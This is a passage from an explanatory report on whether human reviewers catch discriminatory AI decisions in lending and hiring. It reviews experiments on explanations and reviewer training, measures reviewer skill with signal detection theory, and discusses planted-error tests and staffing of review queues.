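Gaudeul and her co-authors at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, wanted to know whether professionals would stop a discriminatory model and accept a fair one. To avoid deceiving anyone with invented applicants, they first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany in February 2023. Each person added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which represented work performance. They also decided how much they would give back if a banker lent them 100 points that grew to 300, which represented repayment. They could keep everything, but on average they repaid 108 points.

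The researchers then trained two models each for hiring and lending, one discriminatory and one fair, to predict who would do well. All the models used age, education, income and an "interview score" from a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The discriminatory models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The lending model was right in 91.7% of cases with gender and nationality and 84.5% without them.

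The fair models were fair only in the sense that they did not use gender or nationality as inputs. The researchers had first tried to correct for both together by reweighting the training data, but dropped the two inputs when they could not get satisfactory results. Income and the other remaining inputs could still have acted as proxies for gender and nationality.

Between June and August 2023, 705 bank staff and 706 human resources staff in the two countries each chose between pairs of these applicants 12 times. Of these staff, 460 had no advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a discriminatory one. Part of their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had done, and this part averaged €4.40 for bank staff and €6.00 for human resources staff.

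The researchers told participants who received discriminatory advice that the model included gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the model had graded each characteristic, in one example with two plus signs beside "Male" and two minus signs beside "Female". Few case reviewers at a real bank would get such a clear warning.

There was no measurable difference in how often the professionals followed fair and discriminatory advice, although the researchers had predicted that they would follow the fair model more. They agreed with even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time. With two applicants to choose from, picking at random would have matched the model 50% of the time.

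This cost them money. The table compares the applicants the professionals chose with those the model recommended.

| Average result of the applicant | Discriminatory advice | Fair advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: points repaid, own choice | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Bankers: points repaid, model's choice | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |
| Human resources: correct sums, own choice | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
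| Human resources: correct sums, model's choice | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |

Without advice, the professionals did no better than chance, and advice did not improve their results. The table probably overstates the models' performance, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people and did not test them on anyone else. The table also shows that the professionals had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory model, which picked better repayers than the fair one, and no financial reason to be fair.

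The professionals often rejected the advice, but it still influenced them. Without advice, the professionals as a whole tended to favour women and Germans, though the bankers alone did not discriminate by gender or nationality. With the fair model, the bias against men disappeared, but German professionals were still biased against Italian applicants. With the discriminatory model, the professionals chose Italians less often. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, also reports that discriminatory advice replaced the bias against men with a bias against women. The longer report is less clear, describing only a smaller bias against men in one passage and the reversal among male professionals in another. It also contradicts itself on whether the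 discriminatory model influenced Germans or Italians more.

The participants could not report their own behaviour reliably. Those who received discriminatory advice rated their model as no less fair than the others did, even though the researchers had told them how it worked. People who said they had relied on the model were no more likely to have followed it. A bank may therefore learn very little by surveying its reviewers about whether they challenge the model.

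### Whether the professionals followed their own prejudices

Before the choices began, the researchers asked participants which characteristics mattered and which kind of applicant they preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians. The more strongly participants said they preferred women or Italians, the more often they chose those applicants, and this link was about equally strong whether the advice was fair, discriminatory or absent.

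One worry about fair models is that accurate advice could, in theory, help a prejudiced reviewer discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman is slightly more creditworthy than a man, and the reviewer prefers men unless the difference is large. With an accurate model, the reviewer can see that the difference is small and picks the man. Without it, the reviewer has to guess, and will sometimes overrate the woman enough to give her the loan. Gaudeul and her co-authors looked for this effect and found no clear pattern of it, which eases the worry.

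The researchers conclude that professionals followed discriminatory advice more often when it matched their own preferences. But someone who prefers men will agree more often with a model that prefers men even if she never looks at its advice. If preferences had changed how much weight people gave the advice, the link between preferences and choices should have been stronger with the discriminatory model than with the fair one, but it was about the same. Discriminatory advice did shift men towards male applicants more than it shifted women, which is some evidence of selective reliance. But the experiment gives much stronger evidence that prejudice persists when people get fair advice than that people take advice selectively.

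### What the participants said about their employers

The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each, and held two online workshops with seven of them, all Italian. The report is inconsistent about how many of the 13 were bankers, with four in one table and nine in another.

The interviewees distinguished their own biases from those of their organisation and of society. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view, expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. Gaudeul and her co-authors infer that reviewers will go along with a biased model if its bias fits the organisation's norms and goals.

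If that is right, a reviewer might see what is wrong with the 30-point deduction and still not report it, because she thinks the bank wants the deduction. But the evidence for this is what a few volunteers said, which the researchers summarised as themes without counts. The experiment could not test it, since no participant had instructions from an employer.

Participants were most willing to let AI analyse data, less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge "soft" qualities such as how well an interview went. They believed they judged individual circumstances better than a model could. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model, and complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. Without that feedback, reviewers cannot tell whether their confidence in their own judgement is justified.

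Fourteen researchers and designers who work on fair AI, and later eight Commission policymakers, discussed the results. The main practical suggestions were that firms should review overrides for bias and test the fairness of both the model's output and the final decisions after people have intervened. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

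That conclusion fits the experiment, but it left out much of what a good reviewer does. The professionals could not ask for a payslip, consult a colleague or refuse both applicants. They made 12 quick choices on an unfamiliar task, and over a third of the bankers who started did not get past the questions that checked their understanding. Field studies in lending have found more favourable results for reviewers.

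### Two studies in which reviewers added something

LendingClub, an American online lender, prices loans with an algorithm. It randomly selects some borrowers for verification, which lets staff review the algorithm's decision. *Second Opinions*, a 2026 conference paper, compares verified and unverified borrowers with identical observable credit profiles. Because the selection was random, a systematic difference between the two groups should come from the human review.

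Borrowers whom staff had checked paid significantly higher interest rates. The changes staff made also predicted who would default, beyond the algorithm's prediction. Koide pointed out that a higher rate can itself cause default, but the researchers conclude that this was not the main explanation and that staff had recognised risks the algorithm missed. They attribute this to staff processing the same borrower information differently. They also suggest that reviewers may have raised rates out of caution, either because they were unsure about the AI's recommendation or because their own interests differed from the lender's (agency concerns).

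Caution would help explain why rates rose overall. If the algorithm's prices were right on average, reviewers who only sorted borrowers better would have raised some rates and lowered others. A reviewer who predicts default well can still be unfair. She might correctly raise rates for risky borrowers in two groups but add a little extra for everyone in one of them, and her changes would still predict default. Ruling this out requires comparing prices and defaults between the groups. A borrower may also object that he pays more than someone with the same profile because staff happened to check his loan.

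Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment on loan evaluation. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview with Arizona State University's ASU News, Lu explains that their algorithm was already highly accurate, so accepting its advice was usually sensible. The gains came from a few cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, as one would expect when the algorithm is usually right.

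Some evaluators could see the algorithm's main reasons and others could not. Those who saw them did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose their disagreements better, wrongly rejecting fewer good borrowers without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who later defaulted. The evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose reasons seemed to contradict each other. If the reviewer at the nurse's bank saw a recommendation to refuse her alongside reasons that were mostly in her favour, he would have a specific ground for doubt.

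Lu presents the fall in wrong rejections as a gain in fairness, and it is one for the people who are no longer wrongly rejected. But wrong rejections can fall overall without being spread more equally across groups. A bank that wanted to check for wrong rejections by its own reviewers would also lack repayment records for the people they refused.

### When the reviewer's presence persuades the customer

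Yang and her co-authors worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks and built a machine learning model to produce advice about a new product, investments in personal loans. Bankers saw the model's advice and had the final say. They changed the type of advice significantly, but its average quality did not fall.

The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made a first decision and then received one of three kinds of advice, assigned at random. Some received the model's advice, labelled as such. Others received the advice that bankers had finalised, labelled as the joint work of a banker and an AI. The rest received the same finalised advice, labelled only as coming from a human.

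Customers followed the bankers' advice more than the model's, especially on riskier investments, and earned more as a result. Mentioning the AI made no significant difference to customers who knew a banker was involved. This suggests that their reason for following the joint advice was not an expectation that a person and a machine would do better together. In a further online experiment, the researchers traced the effect mainly to emotional trust in the adviser.

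The customers gained because the advice was good, but they would have trusted bad advice just as much. A refused applicant who learns that a person reviewed his case may likewise be less inclined to contest the decision, even if the reviewer read nothing. The experiment did not test this, since its customers were deciding about their own money and had not been refused anything. It also measured the quality of the advice and the customers' returns, which would not reveal whether the bankers treated groups of customers differently.

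### Cases that do not fit the form

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a case study from Berlin, describes how reviewers in German consumer lending work. It draws on a roundtable with 13 experts and later interviews with 19, ten of them employees of lending institutions and the others from bodies such as SCHUFA, the financial regulator and debt counselling services. The systems it describes show a green light for approval, a red light for refusal and a yellow light when the result is unclear. When the light is yellow, the loan officer has to bring in a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system.

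Interviewees described applicants whom the system could not represent. One bank employee processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. Another told of a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system treated him as having no income. Züger and her co-authors call this work special case handling. They argue that it differs from correcting an error because the reviewer recognises that the case falls outside what the system can assess.

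Much of this depends on someone being able to record unusual facts. One banker complained that online application forms have no free-text field, so the bank never receives information it didn't ask for. If the nurse's neighbour has an unusual but sound income, neither the reviewer nor the model will see that on such a form.

Discretion can also hurt applicants. A business adviser recalled credit department colleagues turning down a customer because another firm in the same industry had once defaulted. The adviser thought everything else about the customer looked fine.

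These interviews show what reviewers can do and what they are proud of, but not how often special handling produces a good loan or which customers get it, because the researchers did not compare decisions with repayments. Reviewers may also remember the parents on leave better than the applicants they misjudged. The systems did not use machine learning. Managers explained that the software followed fixed rules, although some of the staff who used it every day called it AI. A reviewer who misunderstands how a system works will probably look for the wrong kinds of mistakes.

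### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a model refuses 100 applicants, 10 of whom would have repaid, five in group A and five in group B. A reviewer who finds it easier to understand the circumstances of people in group A approves all five who would have repaid in A, one in B, and no one who would have defaulted. Wrong refusals fall from 10 to 4, so a study of accuracy or profit would show an improvement. But all 4 remaining wrong refusals are in group B, whereas the model's were split equally between the groups. Only a study that compares groups, as the Joint Research Centre's did, would find this.

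Accuracy and fairness can also improve together. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report that loan evaluators at an Asian microloan company predicted more accurately and showed less gender bias when they had both more information and the model's explanations.

Reviewers also differ in what they know beyond the model's inputs. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw the same six characteristics as the discriminatory model. Their only extra information compared with the fair model was the applicant's gender and nationality, which they could not use without discriminating. A reviewer who knows something the model doesn't use, such as when a customer's pension starts, is much better placed to improve on its recommendation.

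Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into a data field. There may be less and less of it to find, since the company's model already uses 20,000 variables (study slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, 2026). Extra information cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the LendingClub researchers credit staff with reading the same information differently.

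Reviewers' incentives also vary. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less value when their interests conflicted with the lender's, and also when they were averse to the algorithm or mentally tired. The slides list personal connections and pressure to meet targets as sources of conflict, both of which push a reviewer towards granting loans. A reviewer who has to explain every default has the opposite incentive, to refuse loans or charge more, because nobody will ask her about a good customer she turned away. A reviewer's errors may therefore reflect her incentives, and a bank can change reviewers' behaviour by changing those incentives, without training them.

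The choice of cases matters too. LendingClub selects borrowers for verification at random, while the nurse's bank sends its reviewers only the referral band, where the model is least certain. Reviewers may add more value in that band than they would across all applicants, or they may only add noise to decisions that are close to a coin toss. The bank could find out by also sending them a random sample of files from outside the band, then comparing repayments and the approval rates of different groups with and without the reviewers' changes. Reviewers would then also see an occasional file like the neighbour's.

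## What training reviewers need and how to test it

Reviewers need to know what an unfair decision looks like, even if they have good information and sensible incentives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses an earlier argument that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Training mainly supplies the knowledge. It may also help with self-control, but it cannot give reviewers the power to change outcomes if the bank withholds it.

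The same paper distinguishes domain experts, who can judge an output because they know the subject, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Case reviewers are closer to domain experts and validators to oversight experts, so a single course for both would teach each group things it already knows.

### What each role needs to know

In the loan example, the skills follow from what each person can see and do.

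| | Case reviewer | Portfolio analyst | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and customers | Which documents prove income, and which circumstances the form misses | Which customers apply through which channel | How the firm defines default and who approved past loans |
| Discrimination law | The protected characteristics, and how a neutral rule can discriminate | Which gaps need a justification, and which group data the firm may hold | What counts as a justification, and as a less discriminatory alternative |
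| Statistics | Why forty files cannot reveal a pattern | Fairness measures, sample sizes, errors in estimated group membership | The same, plus testing models on new data |
| The model's data and limits | A short briefing on what it leaves out, where it errs and which inputs may be proxies | Dates of model changes, and shifts in who applies | The training data, the labels and the code |
| Reason codes | What a code shows about one applicant | How often each code appears in each group | Whether the codes match what the model does |
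| Override or escalate | Override on the facts of a case, escalate a reason that recurs | Escalate a gap, with its margin of error | Escalate a fault, with a tested correction |

A reason code is a short standard phrase, such as "short time at current address", naming an input that lowered the applicant's score. It does not show whether the deduction was larger than the repayment records justify. Reason codes can also be wrong, as some were at Earnest, where employees picked them from an incomplete menu.

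The reviewer handling the nurse's application should both override and escalate. Her payslip settles the doubt about her, so he grants the loan. But the same code will count against the next applicant who has recently moved, so he also reports the deduction. If his training covered only overrides, he would keep correcting the same mistake one applicant at a time.

Without the briefing on the model's limits, reviewers have to guess how far to trust it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance as one way to reduce automation bias. Telling reviewers that the model makes most of its mistakes on people with short credit histories is more useful than telling them it is 90% accurate, because they then know where to spend their time.

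The law requires these skills only in general terms. The abilities listed in Article 14 of the AI Act could serve as a rough syllabus, but Article 26 does not define the competence it requires. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that the necessary skills vary with context, and suggest that overseers of credit scoring may need training in ethical and moral reasoning.

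The EU's 2014 Mortgage Credit Directive lists the minimum knowledge that mortgage lenders' staff must have, including the products, consumer credit law, business ethics and how to assess whether a borrower can repay, but it does not mention statistical models. Bannister (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, argued that compliance and internal audit departments would have to hire people able to probe for bias. His article is an opinion piece rather than a curriculum, and he was an executive at a company that sells risk software.

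### Explanations reveal some biases and hide others

Banks often show reviewers the factors behind a score, hoping they will notice unfair scores. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested this on 350 American online crowdworkers in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. The researchers took real loans from the lending site Prosper and assigned each borrower a fictional gender, so that most men had repaid on time and most women had not. They then trained one kind of model that used gender directly and another that used the applicant's university instead, which acted as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

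Each participant judged ten applicants after seeing the model's prediction. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time, which gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.67. Some participants (206) also saw a bar chart showing how far each input had pushed the prediction up or down.

When the model used gender directly, people who saw the chart were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair. When it used the university, the chart made no significant difference to how fair they thought the model was. In both cases, people with the chart accepted fewer women than people without it, which made their decisions less equal. Even those who had noticed the bias went along with it more. The researchers suggest that explanations help people rationalise a prediction instead of challenging it. One participant justified turning down a graduate of a women's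 college by writing that she "didn't go to a good college".

Accuracy improved with the chart, but this isn't evidence that the chart helped. The researchers had made women worse payers in the data, so participants who copied the model's bias scored as more accurate. A bank that trains a model on biased records and then grades its reviewers against the same records would also reward them for copying the model's bias.

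After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the 80% rule. They also showed some of those with the university model which colleges were associated with women. Neither disclosure changed the decisions of people without the chart. For people with the chart and the university model, both disclosures made decisions more equal and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. When the model used gender directly, people with the chart accepted more women after the disclosure, but the ratio between the groups did not improve significantly.

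Disclosure therefore seems mostly to have undone the harm that explanations had caused. People who had both explanations and disclosure recognised unfairness more often than people who had neither, but did not decide significantly more fairly. Every participant received some disclosure between the two rounds, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of disclosure from that of practice. Some people resisted disclosure entirely, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

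A more careful participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but could not tell from the chart whether the prediction was biased. General training on bias would not have helped her much, because she was already looking for it. She needed a fact about this particular model, which at a bank the analyst or validator would have to find and pass on. At the nurse's bank, it would help to tell reviewers that length of address may stand in for ethnic origin. A bank that knows this should also correct the model, though it may be unable to if it rents the model from a supplier.

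In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a better result for charts that show a model's bias directly. They asked 48 American lay people to grant or deny parole to invented candidates, and compared the results by sex and by ethnicity. The average gap in denial rates between Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points without AI, 19 with AI recommendations, and 14 with recommendations and the chart. Accuracy stayed at about 60%.

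However, each participant made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with it and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps in small samples. An unbiased participant who tossed a coin for every candidate would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers measured almost exactly these gaps. They report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant problem, and people who read the files do not choose at random. Still, because the results are so close to what chance would produce, the experiment is weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer.

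### The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), ran a much larger experiment on credit decisions. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (*Credit where credit is due*, 2025) asked 8,860 British adults online to imagine being the applicant in five cases. An algorithm had accepted one applicant correctly, refused one correctly and refused three wrongly. Participants accepted or challenged each decision and earned money for correct answers.

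The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The second showed only the inputs the algorithm had used, with the importance of each and the direction of its effect. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule. The table gives the share of participants who judged correctly with the first explanation, and the percentage-point change with each of the others.

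| | Data | Inputs used | Both | Both and the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Error: wrong data about the applicant | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Error: relied on a single input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Error: ignored relevant inputs | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

More than 90% of participants accepted the correct decisions, whichever explanation they had, but their responses differed when the decisions were wrong. One error was wrong data, which people could find by comparing the explanation with the applicant's profile. The other two were in the algorithm's logic, and people who knew more about that logic challenged it less, although they felt more confident. Belton and colleagues hypothesise that these participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule but not whether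 the rule was good.

The 30-point deduction is this kind of error. A reviewer who checks the neighbour's reason code against his file will find that he has lived at his address for a short time, and will conclude that nothing is wrong. Training should therefore include cases where every reason code is true but the refusal is wrong.

The participants were consumers, not bank staff, and the experiment tested each type of error only once. The two applicants refused because of the algorithm's faulty logic earned £180,000 and £280,000 a year, so their refusals were stranger than most that a reviewer will see. None of the errors concerned a protected group. In the field experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, professional microloan evaluators were better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm if they saw its main reasons. Reasons may help people who can already judge a loan but mislead those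 who cannot. Neither experiment tested this, but a bank could do so by comparing new and experienced reviewers on the same files.

### Trials of warnings and courses

Explanations and disclosures tell people about a particular model, while courses and warnings are meant to change how people work with any model. The evidence on courses and warnings is thinner and comes from outside finance. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that the benefits of training overseers appear inconsistent across studies.

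The simplest form of training is a warning. In the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified tissue samples with help from an AI that gave wrong advice on one kind of sample, then classified more samples without it. The experiment tested whether people would repeat the AI's mistake on their own, as people had in earlier work. As the title indicates, warning them that the AI could be wrong made this less likely.

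Training can also raise test scores without improving the ability that matters. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) taught people about AI by having them role-play as a language model. Trained participants scored 55.2 on a scale of AI literacy, against 51.4 for a control group, but they did not score significantly higher on recognising persuasion by AI (5.5 against 5.4) or on AI ethics (6.0 in both groups). The study was about persuasion, not oversight, but a bank that measures its training with a literacy questionnaire could easily see the same improvement without learning whether its reviewers catch more unfair refusals.

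Broader education may do more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found less automation bias at the academy, which the study attributes partly to training in decision-making. But the academy also selects whom it admits, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from training.

Subject knowledge also helps reviewers avoid following wrong AI suggestions, but only somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and online lay participants the same teaching questions with an AI's suggested answers. When the suggestion was wrong, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 76% for the lay participants. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), automation bias was much weaker or absent in studies where experts worked on tasks from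 their own jobs. The survey attributes this to lay participants having little incentive to review AI recommendations properly. Results from crowdworkers may therefore exaggerate how often a bank's own reviewers defer to a model, unless the reviewers' workload gives them a similar reason to hurry.

None of these experiments trained bank staff and then measured how many unfair decisions they caught, so a bank that buys a course needs its own way to test whether the course helps staff catch unfair decisions.

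### Skill or willingness

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are unfair and 900 are sound. She flags 30 of the unfair ones before a training course and 50 in a similar batch after it. To judge whether the course worked, her manager also needs to know how many sound refusals she flagged each time.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this problem. Psychologists use the theory to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily she raises the alarm. A flag on an unfair refusal is a hit, and a flag on a sound one is a false alarm. The measure of skill is

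d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Each file gives the reviewer an impression of unfairness. These impressions vary, but they are stronger on average for unfair refusals than for fair ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, she cannot tell fair refusals from unfair ones. She flags every file whose impression exceeds her threshold, and she can lower that threshold without getting better at telling the files apart.

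| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair refusals flagged, of 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Sound refusals flagged, of 900 | 60 | 148 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 16.4% |
| d′ | −0.52 − (−1.50) = 0.98 | 0 − (−0.98) = 0.98 |

Her skill did not change. The course made her flag more refusals, both unfair and sound. If she had flagged 50 unfair refusals and still only 60 sound ones, d′ would have risen to 1.50.

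The lower threshold may still be worth having. With it, reviewers caught 20 more unfair refusals but also flagged 88 more sound ones for a second look, or 4.4 for each extra unfair one. If a second look takes ten minutes, the extra work takes about 44 minutes for every additional applicant the bank treats fairly, and many people would think that worthwhile. But an instruction to flag more files might have achieved the same without a course.

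In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, people received AI advice that was right 75% of the time, through interfaces that showed more or less about it. The interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. People overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore overrode 39% of the wrong advice (the hit rate, 9.7 ÷ 25) and 28% of the correct advice (the false-alarm rate, 20.8 ÷ 75), which gives a d′ of only about 0.3. Their overrides left them wrong in at least 36% of trials, compared with 25% if they had accepted all the advice.

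Courses on automation bias are especially likely to make reviewers reject more outputs without getting better at telling right from wrong, because they teach reviewers to trust the machine less. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against the bias may make overseers discount sound outputs, and that Article 14 gives providers a reason to prefer this because it mentions only over-reliance. This harms the deployer and its customers. In lending, for example, a reviewer who distrusts every refusal will grant some loans that the borrowers cannot repay.

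### Tests with planted errors

To calculate d′, a bank has to know which refusals are unfair, and for real refusals it usually does not. It can instead plant errors by taking old files on loans that customers repaid in full, hiding the outcome and attaching a recommendation to refuse. It then mixes these with files that deserve refusal. A weak applicant can repay through luck, so experienced underwriters should first agree that each planted refusal is wrong.

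Researchers have used this design in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A bank that certified its senior underwriters on experience alone would miss a similar weakness.

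The test should suit the role. Case reviewers can work on planted files, including some in which every reason code is true. An analyst can receive invented portfolios, some with a built-in gap between groups, some without, and some with too few applicants to support any conclusion. A validator can receive a copy of a working model to which a colleague has added a fault, such as the 30-point deduction, and has to find it.

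For case reviewers, the bank should also score the results by applicant group. Suppose a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted refusals in group A and 15 of 50 in group B, and flags 16.4% of sound refusals in both. Her overall hit rate is 50%, as in the example above, but d′ is about 1.50 for group A and 0.45 for group B. She is much better at recognising unfair refusals of group A applicants, and her overall results would not show this.

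A small test gives only a rough measure of one person's skill. With 10 planted errors among 90 sound refusals, the standard error of d′ is more than 0.4, so a score of 0.98 could easily come from someone whose true skill is 0.5 or 1.5. A bank can pool a whole team's scores to judge a course, or combine one reviewer's results over many months. If a reviewer catches every planted error or none, d′ can't be calculated without an adjustment, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. Analysts commonly add 0.5 to the number of files flagged in each group and 1 to the group's total.

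The share of errors in a test also matters, because people who keep meeting errors will look for them. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the FCA's experiment three of the five decisions were. A classroom test with many planted errors shows what reviewers can do when they are alert. To see what they do in routine work, the bank has to plant a few files with errors in the ordinary queue and remove them before any letter goes to a customer. It is fairer to tell reviewers that such files exist, but not which ones they are.

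Firms can instead assess oversight with a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum give examples of items an auditor might check, such as whether the overseer has received adequate training and has a stop button. They point out that a firm could satisfy every item without its overseers catching anything, whereas empirical tests show whether oversight works but need time and people who can design studies. They suggest combining the two, for instance by testing where the checklist gives no clear answer. EDPS (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so attending a course would not by itself show that oversight is effective.

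### Refresher tests and loss of skill

A reviewer who passes a test may fail it months later if she mostly confirms recommendations, because she gets little practice in judging files on her own. The better the model, the less practice she gets. The tissue-sample experiment suggests that people may also learn a system's errors and keep making them when they work without it. For example, a reviewer who has seen hundreds of refusals for short address history may come to regard a recent move as a bad sign in itself.

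The bank can check whether reviewers still have the independent judgement it employs them for by giving them some files without a score or a recommendation. They are losing that judgement if their decisions on these files get worse from one test to the next or move towards the model's known mistakes. Regular work on such files also gives them practice, which helps them regain it.

Reviewers can keep their skill while their knowledge of a model goes out of date. After an update, the model may err on different applicants, and a reviewer who learned the old weak spots will look in the wrong place. Langer and colleagues mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions for a new test, but consider it unclear how often firms should repeat one. Until somebody establishes an interval, a bank can test more often when scores fall between rounds.

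Planted files can also give reviewers the feedback that the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study lacked. A credit reviewer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, but with a planted file the bank can tell her the same day whether she judged it correctly.

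## Reviewing at high volume: which cases, how long, with what powers

A reviewer who catches most of the planted errors in a test may still confirm unfair loan refusals in her daily work, because she may work under worse conditions than in the test. She may have three minutes for a file instead of ten, or see the score and the reason codes but not the payslip that contradicts them. She may also recognise that a refusal is wrong but have no permission to grant the loan.

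In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft advice titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Under this draft, oversight is meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Training supplies ability, but time, information and authority depend on the firm's budget and rules.

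### How many people the work needs

A lender that makes 100,000 credit decisions a month and wants someone to spend ten minutes on each needs about 16,700 hours of review a month. A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, so the lender needs about 104 reviewers. If it refers only a band of 5% of decisions for review, the 5,000 files take about 830 hours and need 5.2 reviewers. If meetings, training and holidays leave each reviewer only 120 hours a month for files, the lender needs 139 reviewers for all the decisions or 7 for the band.

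Small staffing shortfalls matter. If the lender hires five people for 5.2 people's work, they can handle 4,800 files a month, 200 fewer than arrive. If a marketing campaign then brings in weaker applicants and the band grows to 8% of applications, the same five people have six minutes per file. Review time has then fallen by 40% without anyone at the lender deciding to cut it, and the change may go unnoticed unless someone measures it.

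Reviewers who are short of time will probably skip checking the documents, which is the most useful part of the review because the documents are their main source of facts that the model lacks. Reading a score and its reason codes takes a minute or so, and comparing a payslip with the application and the account transactions takes most of the remaining time.

Reporting a fault also takes time. If a reviewer needs half an hour to describe her suspicion about the 30-point deduction, she falls three files behind and looks slow to a manager who counts only completed files. The FSB draft suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions, which would at least stop penalising her for taking that time.

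### Which files a person should read

When a firm has a limited number of reviewers, the choice of files largely determines which faults they can find. Suppose the lender automatically approves 60,000 of its 100,000 applications, automatically refuses 35,000 and refers 5,000. The deduction for a short address history has wrongly moved 1,000 people, including the nurse's neighbour, from the referral band into the automatic refusals. In all, 7,000 of the refused applicants moved recently. The table shows how many of the 1,000 would appear, on average, in a sample of 300 files from each source.

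| Source of the 300 files | Wrong automatic refusals among them | What reviewers would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Referral band | 0 | Everyone whom the fault moved out of the band |
| Random sample of all decisions | 3 | Rare faults |
| Random sample of automatic refusals | 9 | Wrong approvals |
| Automatic refusals of recent movers | 43 | Faults that affect other people |
| Appeals against automatic refusals | 9, if the wrongly refused appeal as often as others | People who do not appeal |

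Lenders have a good reason to send borderline scores to reviewers, because a single document can change the right decision near a cut-off. But the score determines which cases are borderline, so an error in the score can also send the wrong files to reviewers. The FSB draft gives a similar example, in which people step in when the AI reports low confidence in its output. They would not step in when the AI is wrong but reports high confidence.

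Files from a group that the lender suspects it treats unfairly contain the most faults, but the portfolio analyst first has to spot the possible unfairness. Reviewers also need comparable files from other applicants to tell whether the problem is specific to one group, such as recent movers. If the group is an ethnic one, giving only its members a second chance could itself be unlawful discrimination. It is safer to use these files to find the fault and then correct the model for everyone.

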